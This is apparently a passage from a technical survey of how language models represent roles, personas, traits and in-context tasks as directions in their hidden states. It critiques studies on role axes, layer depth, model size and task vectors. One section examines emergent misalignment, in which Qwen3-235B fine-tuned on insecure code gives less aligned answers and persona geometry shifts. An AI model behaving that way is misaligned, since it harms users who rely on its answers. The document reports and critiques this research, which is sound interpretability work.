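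It also matters whether the hidden states come from the user's tokens or the model's. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation in which the model had taken on a persona called Aura. They replayed it while keeping the model near the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, only on the tokens it wrote. Readings on the user's tokens hardly changed, even though a different persona was now answering. Averaging over the whole conversation would therefore dilute the role's effect with states that barely depend on the role.

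The best position for reading a steering vector varies between experiments. For moods, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports success rates of about 73% with vectors read at the marker that opens a speaker's header and 99% at the marker that closes it. But in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), which covers the Big Five personality traits, vectors averaged over the input prompt steered most reliably, those averaged over answers were less reliable, and those from the last prompt token failed.

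### A base model reading another model's replies

Lu and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Gemma 2 27B shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the instruction and the text afterwards. They fed replies that the instruct model had written in its roles to the base model, which has had only pre-training, and built role vectors and principal components from the base model's hidden states. For every role, the two models' vectors had a cosine above 0.99, and their first three principal components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The default assistant again lay at one end of PC1. Lu and colleagues suggest that base models already have these axes, inherited from the pre-training text.

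Alternatively, two closely related networks may represent the same text similarly. The instruct model is a further-trained copy of the base model, so the two share a coordinate system, and both process the bard's verses and the engineer's specifications. Any model that distinguishes verse from specifications would separate these roles, whether or not it represents who is speaking.

The figure of 0.99 is the weaker part of the evidence, because vectors that share a large mean can have a very high cosine for that reason alone. If the average role vector were the same in both models and ten times as long as a typical role's deviation from it, the cosine would be 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, even if the deviations in the two models were unrelated. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which averaging over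 all tokens gave cosines of about 1.000 for random pairs of words because one early token dominated every average. Averaging over reply tokens leaves out the start of the prompt, but a shared mean can remain.

Principal component analysis removes the mean, so the cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 are more informative. They are far too high for chance. They also leave room for differences: of the ten most extreme roles on each component, only three are the same in both models. (The lists that the appendix gives for the base model match those that the main text gives for the instruct model, so one table seems to have its labels swapped. The overlap is the same either way.)

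The comparison also wasn't symmetrical, because the instruct model was processing text it had generated and the base model was not. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) shows that authorship can change the directions along which Llama 3.1 70B represents how surprising the last token was and how uncertain the next one is. In the instruct model, the directions for its own replies were nearly orthogonal to those for another model's replies, with the chat format unchanged. Some of the mismatch between the two Gemmas may come from this asymmetry rather than from a change in how they represent personas.

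A better test of inheritance uses text the base model generates itself. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, using OLMo-3-7B and four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character in the third person and had the model continue the story. Adding the resulting vectors to the finished instruct model strengthened the same traits, which is good evidence that post-training keeps some directions from pre-training. But the result doesn't show what the directions represent, because these vectors are also averages over generated text, and a direction for cruel prose would also make the instruct model write more cruelly.

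### Identical replies in the Granularity Axis study

Holding the text constant requires teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a fixed reply instead of letting it write one. Qin and colleagues did this with their 75 social roles in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They combined every role with five prompt templates and 48 questions, for 18,000 inputs per model. After each question they inserted the default assistant's reply, which was the same for every role and up to 256 tokens long. They read the hidden states at layer 18 in four places and recomputed the contrast between high-level and low-level roles separately in each. Each template ends in the same words for every role, so the identity of the last token doesn't indicate the role.

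When the replies were identical, the rank correlation between a role's level and its position on the axis was 0.934 in Qwen and 0.964 in Llama, about the same as with the models' own replies. The instruction therefore affects the hidden states independently of the text written under it. But each contrast uses the level labels, which makes a high rank correlation nearly automatic, so these correlations are weak evidence of how strong the effect is.

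A second experiment gives a stricter test. It used eight domains, such as housing and healthcare, and described an actor at each of five levels, from one resident to a national authority. Each description came with neutral or worried instructions and with ordinary or formal language, which makes 160 prompts. With 24 questions, there were 3,840 observations per model and position. For each domain, Qin and colleagues built the axis from the other seven and then projected the held-out domain onto it. They fitted the projections $p_i$ with

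$$p_i = (a + bA_i + cF_i)\,z_i + dA_i + eF_i + \text{domain constant} + \text{error}$$

where $z_i$ is the standardized level, $A_i$ and $F_i$ mark worried and formal prompts, and *a* to *e* are the fitted coefficients. The partial *R*² is the share of the variance left after accounting for emotion, formality and domain that the three terms multiplied by $z_i$ then explain.

| Position | Rank correlation, 75 roles (Qwen, Llama) | Rank correlation, held-out domains | Partial *R*² of scale |
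|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the role prompt | 0.965, 0.940 | 0.987, 0.887 | 0.937, 0.743 |
| Last token of the question | 0.943, 0.954 | 0.987, 1.000 | 0.553, 0.381 |
| Just before the reply | 0.958, 0.932 | 0.950, 0.987 | 0.864, 0.714 |
| Fixed reply | 0.934, 0.964 | 0.925, 1.000 | 0.036, 0.153 |

The levels keep their order at every position, even in domains not used to build the axis. This transfer is easier than it sounds, because the descriptions follow a template in which only the words for the domain change. Phrases such as "one national authority" recur in all eight domains. The axis doesn't measure scale alone, because formality also moves the projections. On the fixed reply in Qwen, switching a neutral prompt from ordinary to formal language shifts the average projection by 1.45 units, about half the distance between the lowest and highest levels.

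### How an ordering outlives its share of the variance

The partial *R*² falls to 0.036 in Qwen while the held-out rank correlation stays at 0.925. This can happen because rank correlation measures only whether the levels are in order, while partial *R*² measures how much of the variance they explain. Suppose five levels lie at positions 1 to 5 on an axis, and three fixed replies shift every level by −20, 0 and +20. The levels stay in perfect order within each reply and after averaging across replies. But the variance is 2 across levels and 267 across replies, so level accounts for less than 1% of the total.

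Something similar probably happened in Qwen. Calculations from the published coefficients and partial *R*² show that, between the end of the role prompt and the fixed reply, the variance along the axis due to scale drops from 6.7 to 0.8 squared units, while the unexplained variance rises from 0.45 to 21. At the reply, neighbouring levels are about 0.7 units apart, and individual readings scatter by about 4.6. If that scatter were independent across readings, averaging over 24 questions would leave an error of about 0.9 in each level's mean, enough to put many neighbours in the wrong order. The order mostly holds, so much of the scatter is probably common to all the levels. The question and its fixed reply are the obvious source, since the regression has no term for them.

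This also explains why the partial *R*² is so high at the role prompt. The question comes later and can't affect the state there, so the reading is the same for all 24 questions. Part of the later decline occurs because other content arrives.

Llama's decline has a different cause, which is that the trace of the instruction itself becomes much weaker. The variance due to scale falls from 0.49 to 0.04, while the unexplained variance rises only from 0.17 to 0.23. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a general process that could produce this. When runs have different prompts but the same continuation, the difference between their hidden states shrinks roughly as a power of the number of tokens. Beyond the first layer, it shrinks faster in trained networks than in random ones. The paper suggests that whatever persists of the prompt in generated text is carried by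 the text itself. If the difference fell as the inverse square root of the number of tokens, its average over 256 tokens would be about 12% of its value at the first token. That exponent is only an illustration, but it shows that a mean over a fixed reply depends on the reply's length.

Roles can differ along only a few directions on the fixed reply even when the partial *R*² is small. The partial *R*² describes individual readings, whereas a role spectrum describes each role's average over the same questions, so effects common to all roles cancel. Scale could still dominate the differences that remain. Qin and colleagues report PC1's share only for the models' own replies and give no spectrum for the four separate positions.

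Their data show that a dimension count from one position can't stand in for counts from others. In Qwen, the axis built at the end of the role prompt and the axis built from the model's own replies both order the roles well, but their cosine is only 0.160. Only about 3% of the squared length of one lies along the other, so the same attribute has nearly perpendicular directions at the two positions. One dimension might be enough for it at each position, but pooling hidden states from both positions would require two. A vector taken from the role prompt may also be the wrong one for monitoring replies.

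### A spectrum from fixed text

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a spectrum with the text held constant. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct generated one reply to each question under a neutral prompt, then processed that reply under two other prompts, one describing a dangerously reckless writer and the other a careful one. The paper takes the difference between the two average states. An automatic check confirmed that the reply's tokens were identical both times. The paper used 12 such pairs in each of four domains, with parallel sets for style, such as formal against casual, and for topic.

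The stable rank is the total squared length of the differences divided by their squared length along the leading direction. It is the uncentred counterpart of $1/p_1$. It ranges from 2.01 to 2.33 for persona, 2.15 to 2.47 for style and 2.80 to 4.31 for topic. A few directions can therefore dominate when the reply can't contribute any differences, but persona prompts are hardly more concentrated than style prompts under the same procedure.

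The persona figure is weak evidence about roles in general. All 12 pairs are variations on a contrast between reckless and careful, so they should share a direction, and that direction counts in full because the differences are not centred. The calculation also stacks differences from 24 neighbouring layers, which are likely to resemble one another. There is no matching spectrum from free replies, so the effect of the text on the count is unknown.

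*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* measures participation ratios at the last prompt token, so they also exclude the model's prose. However, they describe only the state from which a reply starts.

### Separating the two sources

A direct comparison would use one list of roles and read the reply tokens under three conditions:

1. **Instruction only.** Each role's prompt, followed by the default assistant's reply to the question.
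2. **Text only.** The default prompt, followed by the reply that the model wrote in the role.
3. **Both.** Each role's prompt, followed by its own reply, as in the published studies.

The first two positions in the table above need no extra runs because the model processes them anyway. The analysis would compute a separate centred spectrum for each position and condition, along with the cosines between their leading directions. If the usual spectrum nearly matched the text-only one, the published counts would mainly reflect how many ways the text varies. If it matched the instruction-only one instead, that would support the view that the model maintains a representation of the role itself.

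The counts in the three conditions need not add up. If $a_r$ is the centred effect of the instruction and $t_r$ that of the text, and the two simply add, the covariance of the usual role vectors is

$$S = S_a + S_t + S_{at} + S_{at}^{\top}$$

where $S_{at}$ is the covariance between the two effects. A pirate instruction and pirate prose may well push the state the same way. If their effects along one direction have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and are perfectly correlated, the variance there is 9, not 5. Agreement of this kind along the leading direction would make PC1 look more dominant than it is in either source alone, and would lower the participation ratio.

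Using the same text under every instruction can also distort the results. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama 3.1 70B read replies it had written under eight personas, and the model was less certain of the next token when the persona in the prompt didn't match the one in the text. The default assistant's reply fits a consultant much better than a pirate, so the instruction-only condition could contain a direction for mismatch. Mismatch would grow with a role's distance from the default, which would make this direction look like an Assistant Axis. Repeating the condition with replies written in a few other roles would test for this, because the mismatch would then be smallest for the role that wrote the reply.

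No published study appears to have made the full comparison. Qin and colleagues have the positions and the fixed replies but not the spectra, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* has a fixed-text spectrum for only one narrow contrast. Collecting the missing data would be fairly quick, since a model processes an existing reply much faster than it generates a new one. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in educational tasks, already computes vectors from the prompt average, the last prompt token and the reply average, but uses only the reply average in its experiments.

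## How does the number of directions vary with layer, model size and training?

Most of the counts so far come from a single layer of a fully trained model. The directions that separate roles rotate from layer to layer, but the roles keep much the same arrangement along them. In two pairs of models that differ mainly in size, the same roles spread over more directions in the larger model. There is less evidence about training. In one model, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the participation ratio of persona prompts near the last layer and hardly changed it elsewhere.

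### Directions that turn with depth

Both the number of directions that the roles fill and the directions themselves can change from one layer to the next. If a layer only rotated the role vectors, PC1 would point somewhere else, but the variances in the spectrum and the participation ratio would stay the same. Oskin found something close to this in the earlier part of 12-layer models trained on web text, where a rotation fitted to ordinary tokens also mapped the representations of concepts from layer to layer, with an *R*² of 0.93.

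Trait vectors also change direction across layers, and much of the change happens at one layer. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophantic and humorous, using prompts that elicit each trait and prompts that suppress it. Each vector's direction drifted in the early layers, changed sharply at the attention step of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and then stayed nearly constant through the remaining layers. Izawa and colleagues report that hidden states for ordinary text don't follow this pattern, so the sharp change seems to be specific to traits.

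Pooling hidden states from before and after such a turn would count one trait as two directions. The turn also comes at different depths in the two models. Layer 20 is about 70% of the way through Qwen's 28 layers, while layer 14 is less than halfway through Llama's 32. Layers at the same relative depth may therefore be at different stages of processing, which matters when comparing models.

The roles can keep their order along a component even while the component turns. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, checked this with six instructions: use emoji, write only in capitals, answer in Chinese, respond as an Indian assistant, refuse to answer, and be frustrated. They compared the positions of the six along each principal component across layers, using rank correlations:

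| Component | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| PC2 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| PC3 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

These are absolute values because the sign of a component is arbitrary. Two unrelated rankings of six items would average about 0.37. PC1 is clearly stable in both models, while the next two components are stable in Llama but only moderately stable in Qwen. Some stability is inevitable because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so neighbouring layers hold much the same vector.

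### Alignment with PC1 at every layer

Qin and colleagues rebuilt their Granularity Axis, the contrast between roles of large and small social scale, at each layer. In Qwen3-8B, the five levels of social scale first line up in order at layer 3, fall out of order at layers 5 to 7, and stay in order from layer 8 to the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, the order breaks only at layers 4 and 5. The levels are in order at 59 of 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and at all 80 layers in Llama-3.1-70B. In the two 8B models, the axis also stays close to PC1, with cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99 across layers.

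The success in all 80 layers is best read as one or two successes that persist with depth, rather than 80 independent ones. The contrast almost automatically places the two highest levels above the two lowest, so the remaining test is mostly whether individuals fall below groups and institutions below nations. Arbitrary labels would pass that test about one time in four. Neighbouring layers also tend to pass or fail together because their hidden states are so similar.

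Rebuilding the axis at each layer also hides any change in its direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the order of the roles stays the same at layer 14, where Izawa and colleagues' trait vectors change direction. An axis computed only at layer 10 might order the roles badly at layer 20.

For Lu and colleagues' longer list of characters, the cosine between PC1 and the Assistant Axis stays above 0.60 at every layer, so more than 36% of PC1's squared length lies along that axis. But the cosine doesn't measure how much of the variance PC1 explains. PC1's share of the variance could fall from a half to a fifth between layers while the cosine stayed the same, and the participation ratio would then increase several-fold. Lu and colleagues' counts come from the middle layer, so we can't tell from them whether this happens.

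### Personas share fewer features in deeper layers

Researchers can also study the effect of depth with sparse autoencoders, whose learned features can be counted and often interpreted. *Many Are My Names* applies this method to Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, and compares five speakers: the default assistant, a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. Each speaker answered thousands of emotional messages, and the researchers recorded which features were active at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I".

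They dropped features that fired too rarely, were almost equally active in all settings, or depended on the prompt's exact wording. Of the rest, they kept only those that had a consistent effect when added to the hidden states. A feature counts as present for a speaker if its share of activation for that speaker is at least half of its largest share among the five speakers.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
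|---|---|---|---|
| Features left after filtering | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Share present for one speaker | 53–58% | 35–46% | 26–35% |
| Implied number for one speaker | 57–63 | 79–104 | 51–69 |
| Present for all five speakers | 24 | 20 | 9 |

The share of features present for each speaker falls by almost half, while the number present for each speaker rises and then returns to roughly where it started. The share falls because the pool of features grows and the speakers overlap less. The same thing happens in Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 7 and 23, the share drops from 42–57% to 22–42%, the filtered pool grows from 274 features to 417, and the set common to all five speakers shrinks from 45 to 10.

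Most of the growth in Gemma comes from features that set a reply's tone, such as gritty or childlike, or introduce a subject, such as teaching or machinery. There are 7 of these features at layer 9, 72 at layer 17 and 78 at layer 22. The early layers seem to determine what kind of speaker the model will portray, and the later ones add details such as tone and subject.

These data don't settle whether personas occupy more dimensions in deeper layers. Five speakers can span at most four directions after centring. Centring also removes any feature that is equally active in all five, so a smaller common core does not by itself change the spectrum. The participation ratio depends on how evenly the speakers differ, and it reaches its maximum of 4 only when all five are equally far from one another.

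In Gemma, the personas' overlaps with the assistant become less even with depth. The study divides the number of features that each persona shares with the assistant by the number expected if their features were independent. The results range from 0.90 to 1.22 at layer 9 and from 0.55 to 1.64 at layer 22, with the English teacher always closest to the assistant. The participation ratio would rise if all the speakers grew more different from one another, but one direction could dominate if some personas stayed near the assistant while others moved far away. The overlaps are also harder to interpret because the filter keeps fewer than 1% of the active features and, by design, discards those common to every setting.

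### One thousand personas and 94 layers

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* gives the most detailed layer profile, covering 1,000 personas at all 94 layers of Qwen3-235B. Its list of personas is much longer than those in the role studies and comes from an existing collection of short descriptions, such as a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora. With 1,000 personas, small-sample bias would lower a true participation ratio of 50 only to about 48. The hidden states come from the final token of the prompt, so there is no sampling error from replies.

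The paper plots the original model's participation ratio at each layer but gives numbers only for the differences between that model and its fine-tuned variants. Such a curve would be hard to interpret on its own anyway, because the first and last layers have features unrelated to character.

In the first few layers, a hidden state mostly reflects its own token. Each prompt ends with the persona's description, so unless a chat template adds something afterwards, the final token comes from the last word of that description, which is "flora" for the tour guide. The ratio in these layers would therefore measure how varied the last words are. If the template did add a fixed ending, all 1,000 states would start out identical, and in the early layers they would differ only slightly, through what attention had added so far.

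The last layers prepare the next token, and ordinary text already fills many more directions there than in the middle layers. In Oskin's models, which have 125 million parameters and a width of 768, the participation ratio of ordinary tokens drops to about 10 in the middle of the network and climbs to 70 or more at the last layer. If the dimensionality of persona shifts followed the same pattern, it would be wrong to attribute that pattern to the prompts.

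Large models, especially those with massive activations in the middle layers, may have a different profile for ordinary text. The best baseline would come from the same model. One could take 1,000 sentences of similar length that assign no persona, read their hidden states at the same position, and divide one ratio by the other at each layer. Other kinds of instruction would also be useful to compare, since they may take effect at different depths.

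### The same roles in larger models

Qin and colleagues compared model sizes using the same templates, questions and 75 social roles for every model. They tested 8B and 32B models from the Qwen3 family, and 8B and 70B models from the Llama 3.1 family. They weighted all replies equally, without filtering for quality. Before looking at the results, they chose the layer in each larger model at the same relative depth as in the smaller one.

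| Model | Layer | PC1 share | Range the PC1 share allows | Participation ratio | Participation ratio without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 36 | 52.6% | 1.9–3.6 | 3.39 | 12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 of 64 | 46.0% | 2.2–4.7 | 4.42 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 42.5% | 2.4–5.5 | 5.03 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45 of 80 | 31.2% | 3.2–10.3 | 8.56 | 25 |

In both families, the participation ratio rises with size and the PC1 share falls. These are close to being the same finding. The reciprocal of the participation ratio is the sum of the squared shares, which splits into a part from PC1 and a part from everything else:

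$$\frac{1}{PR} = p_1^2 + \sum_{j \ge 2} p_j^2$$

The left side falls by 0.069 from the smaller Qwen model to the larger, and the square of the PC1 share accounts for 0.065 of that. In Llama, the left side falls by 0.082 and the square of the PC1 share by 0.083, so PC1 accounts for slightly more than the whole change. The participation ratio is near the top of the range that PC1 allows in all four models, so the other components contribute little to it.

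The last column of the table removes PC1 and rescales the remaining shares to total 100%. It follows from the published figures:

$$PR_{\text{rest}} = \frac{(1-p_1)^2}{1/PR - p_1^2}$$

The variance outside PC1 also becomes more evenly spread in larger models, which is better evidence that they use more directions. The ratio rises from 12 to 20 in Qwen and from 18 to 25 in Llama. With only 75 roles, these values are probably too low, especially the higher ones, so the true gaps may be wider.

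The leading direction has much the same meaning in all four models, with a cosine between PC1 and the Granularity Axis of 0.96 to 0.98. The variance in other directions grows with model size relative to the variance along PC1. The ratio rises from 0.90 in the smaller model to 1.17 in the larger one for Qwen, and from 1.36 to 2.20 for Llama. A larger model may draw finer distinctions between roles on the same level, such as a museum director and a hospital administrator. Alternatively, it may write more varied replies, which would affect the role vectors because they are averages over each model's own text. Repeating the comparison with identical replies would help to separate these explanations.

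The comparison also uses only one layer from each model. If the participation ratio changes quickly with depth and a larger model reaches a given stage of processing slightly earlier or later, depth could explain part of the apparent effect of size. Comparing each model's highest and lowest values across all layers would be safer.

### Why 4, 8 and 19 are not a scaling law

Lu and colleagues counted 4, 8 and 19 components for roles in models with 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters, respectively. The increase may not be due to size, because the models come from three companies and also differ in training data, architecture and post-training.

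The numbers don't fit a simple curve either. If the count grew as a power of the number of parameters, the exponent would be about 4 between 27 and 32 billion parameters, and about 1 between 32 and 70 billion. For traits, the same three models need 4, 4 and 7 components, which would give exponents of 0 and 0.7.

Qin and colleagues' data show how much model family can matter. Qwen3-32B has a participation ratio of 4.42, lower than the 5.03 of Llama-3.1-8B, although it is four times as large. Comparing only those two models would suggest that larger models use fewer directions.

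Even the order of the model families depends on what is counted. Malik and ElSherief counted the directions that reveal a single instruction. They trained a linear classifier to tell whether a prompt contained the instruction, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this until the classifier did no better than chance. At layer 20 this took 18 to 23 directions in Llama3-8B and 26 to 36 in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the persona. These counts differ by nearly half, although the two models are almost the same size. Qwen has the higher numbers here but the lower one in Qin and colleagues' 8B models. The two results are compatible because a direction can reveal an instruction while holding almost none of the variance, and because the Qwen models are from different generations.

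If participation ratio follows a power law in model size, the two sizes Qin and colleagues measured in each family give an exponent of 0.19 for Qwen and 0.25 for Llama. A model ten times as large would then have a participation ratio 1.5 to 1.8 times as high. But a power law fits any two points perfectly, so testing it would require five or more sizes from one family, trained with the same recipe. Without that test, there is little basis for predicting how many directions roles fill in the largest current models, most of which are closed to this kind of measurement.

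### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to behave badly in many settings after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as code with security holes. One explanation is that this fine-tuning shifts the model's default character towards a darker one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that it also damages the model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct, and calls this damage persona-model collapse.

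To test the idea, the researchers compared three variants of Qwen3-235B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned on secure code with the same settings. The secure variant controls for the effects of fine-tuning on code in general. For alignment, judged from open-ended answers, the original scored 93 out of 100, the secure variant 82 and the insecure variant 61.

At the final layer, the participation ratio of the 1,000 personas is 10.5% lower in the insecure variant than in the original and about 3.5% lower in the secure variant, a gap of about 7 percentage points. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap is 0.52 points. Seven layers with a gap as large as the final layer's would produce that average by themselves, so the two variants may hardly differ in most layers.

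With only one training run per condition, it is hard to judge how surprising a 7-point gap is. Fine-tuning on harmless code moved the ratio by half that much, and a second run on the same data in a different order might move it by a different amount. The paper's error bands don't include this variation, and they probably also understate the variation due to the choice of personas. A simple average varies only half as much across repeated draws of 80% of one list as it would across new lists of 1,000 personas.

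### Does a lower ratio mean that personas have collapsed?

The paper's main geometric argument is that a shift towards a darker character can't explain the fall. If fine-tuning moved every persona vector by the same amount, centring would remove the shift and leave the participation ratio unchanged. The argument is sound but, as the paper acknowledges, it rules out only a perfectly uniform shift. If a kindly teacher moved further towards the dark end than a gangster who was already there, the spectrum would change even though the model still represented both clearly.

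An invented case shows how poorly the participation ratio tracks collapse in the everyday sense. Suppose that personas vary along 20 directions with a variance of 1 in each:

| Change | Differences between personas | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | as before | 20 |
| Every persona moves by the same vector | as before | 20 |
| Every persona moves halfway to the average | half as large | 20 |
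| Two of the 20 directions disappear | smaller | 18 |
| Variance along one direction rises from 1 to 2.7 | larger | 17.9 |

The ratio does not change when all the characters become more alike, which is the most obvious kind of collapse. It can fall by about 10% because the model has lost two distinctions, or because it has exaggerated one and kept all the others.

The behavioural results fit exaggeration at least as well as loss. Models from four families answered 30 questions about morality as each of 100 personas, on a scale from 0 to 5. After fine-tuning on insecure code, their answers moved towards the ends of the scale. In GPT-4o, for example, the share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. The spread between the personas' average answers also grew, by an average of 70% across the four families. Both changes are roughly what one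 would expect if a single contrast had grown at the expense of finer ones.

Consistency across ten answers to the same question from the same persona also fell, by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. This is the best evidence that training damaged the mechanism behind personas, because an exaggerated but intact persona should still give the same answer each time. But most of the drop also occurs with secure code, which is harmless, so only the remainder can be related to misalignment.

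None of the four model families lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, so the models had not simply become less capable. The researchers asked three of the original models to play eight toxic characters, such as a corrupt gang enforcer. In these roles, the models rated care and fairness low, while the insecure variants, answering without an assigned role, still rated them high. The insecure models therefore don't just behave like one of these villains, although eight is a small sample of the villains a model could play.

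However, fine-tuning also damaged Qwen3-235B's open-ended answers, whose coherence fell from 99 out of 100 to 46 with secure code and 51 with insecure code. The secure variant is slightly less coherent but has the higher participation ratio, so incoherence alone doesn't explain the gap. It isn't clear that gentler training would have the same effect. When the researchers trained two other Qwen models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with a learning rate one-twentieth as high, the spread between personas grew by only 4 to 16%, but they did not measure the geometry of those models.

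The 10% drop occurs in the final layer, where the model has nearly finished choosing its next token and where the participation ratio expands in ordinary text. The drop may therefore mean only that a model trained on thousands of similar pieces of code has a narrower range of predictions after any prompt. The geometric analysis includes only persona prompts, so it can't show whether the drop is specific to personas. If prompts about unrelated topics showed the same drop, it would be misleading to describe the change as damage to the model's representation of characters.

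A more direct test of collapse would compare, at each layer, the distance between different personas with the distance between paraphrases of the same persona. If the distance between personas shrank relative to the distance between paraphrases, the model would distinguish characters less well, regardless of how the number of directions changed. Repeating the comparison over several training runs would show whether that change is larger than the variation between runs.

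Other stages of training have received even less attention. Lu and colleagues compared how well the leading directions match between the base and instruct versions of Gemma, but not how many directions each version has. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced only four traits through pre-training. Counting the directions for one fixed list of roles at successive checkpoints of a single model would show whether training adds directions gradually or forms most of them early.

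## Do in-context tasks and other instructions use as few directions?

The low dimension counts for roles would be less remarkable if every kind of prompt produced them, including worked examples and instructions about format, subject matter or safety. No published study appears to have applied Lu and colleagues' procedure for roles to these other prompts. The closest results are an estimate of 68 to 74 dimensions for in-context tasks and a ranking of system prompts by how many layers they change, but neither measures the same quantity as the role studies.

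### How examples become a task vector

Given "France → Paris, Peru → Lima, Kenya →", a language model will usually write "Nairobi", although the prompt never mentions capitals. Inferring a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that the model condenses the examples into a single hidden state, called a task vector, which depends on the task but very little on the particular examples. When this vector was inserted into the model as it processed a prompt without examples, the model could still perform the task.

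*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) sets out the procedure for one task:

1. Write 100 prompts, each with 60 examples of the task and one new input.
2. At every layer, record the hidden states at the last token before the answer, and reduce them to one vector per layer.
3. Insert each vector at the same position and layer in prompts without examples, and measure how often the model answers correctly.
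4. Keep the layer whose vector gives the highest accuracy.

The best layer can differ from task to task. This doesn't matter when only one working vector is needed, but vectors from different layers can't go into the same principal component analysis. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a related method that instead averages the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token to produce what is called a function vector.

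A vector from a single prompt still depends on the examples in it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, blocked attention so that the last token of a prompt could draw on only one example at a time, and recorded a function vector for each example. In Gemma-2-2B, a weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the full prompt's function vector (average cosine of at least 0.925). If each example contributes a shared task part and a part of its own, the task part should be more prominent in vectors from longer prompts and in averages over many prompts.

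### A cloud of tasks

A comparison with the role vectors would need one averaged vector for each of a few hundred tasks, all from the same layer and position. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* follows this design for software tools, but averages only two or three requests per tool, which leaves a lot of noise in each vector. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* covers six in-context tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, but analyzes individual hidden states instead of task averages. Six task averages could differ along at most five directions, so most of the 30 components it reports must describe other differences, such as which word the prompt asks about.

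Tasks are also harder to compare than roles because they often need different inputs. Every role can answer the same 240 questions, but one task needs countries and another needs athletes. The effect of the inputs then doesn't cancel, so two task vectors may differ partly because of it. One solution is to choose tasks that accept the same inputs, such as translating an English word, giving its opposite or making it plural. Another is to subtract the hidden state for the same input without examples, which gives a shift vector.

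Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give a formula that separates the task from the input. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden tasks, such as rolls of a die with an unknown bias. In most layers, the hidden state at a given position is approximately

$$h \approx \mu + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\theta_k + \nu_s$$

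Here $\mu$ is the mean state at that position, $\theta_k$ is the vector for task *k* after subtracting the mean, and $\nu_s$ depends only on the current token *s*. The weights $\beta_k$ are non-negative, sum to one, and closely follow the probability of each task given the sequence so far. The hidden state therefore starts near the middle of the task vectors and moves towards the correct task's vector as evidence accumulates.

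By this formula, *K* tasks span at most *K* − 1 directions, however many examples the prompt contains. Individual prompts can span many more, because *V* different tokens can add as many as *V* − 1 directions through $\nu_s$. Yan and colleagues built most of their task spaces from three tasks, which always lie in a plane, so the design limited these spaces to two dimensions.

Yan and colleagues also applied the method to personas. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements that one persona would make, with no role instruction, and asked for another statement. The weight on that persona rose from a third to 0.95. Examples can therefore move a model towards a persona much as they move it towards a task, so there is good reason to measure both kinds of cloud in the same model. The experiment used only three personas, so it can't be used to count directions either.

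### The estimate of 68 to 74 dimensions

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, give the most direct estimate for a large set of tasks. They took 34 relations from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as a country's capital or a person's language. For each relation, they gave Llama-3-8B 90 queries, each preceded by 12 examples, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They used layer 30 of 32 because task information at this position began to affect the answers only after about layer 15.

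They did not run a principal component analysis of these states. They put the states in a matrix *H*, with one row per prompt, and put the output vector of each correct answer's first token in a matching matrix *Y*. Then they computed

$$C = \frac{1}{n}H^{\top}Y$$

and counted how many singular values of *C* they needed to reach 98% of the sum of squares. The result was 68 to 74 as the number of examples in the prompt varied from 2 to 12, with an average of 71 and no clear trend. It fell to 61 or 62 when they used more data for the estimate, which they attribute to noise in the smaller samples. In Qwen2.5-7B the same rule gave 45.

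The rows are single prompts, and this matters more than anything else about the estimate. After centring, the averages for 34 relations could differ along at most 33 directions. The other directions must reflect differences within relations, as we can see by splitting *C* into two parts:

$$C = \sum_{r}\frac{n_r}{n}\,\bar{h}_r\,\bar{y}_r^{\top} + \sum_{r}\frac{n_r}{n}\,C_r$$

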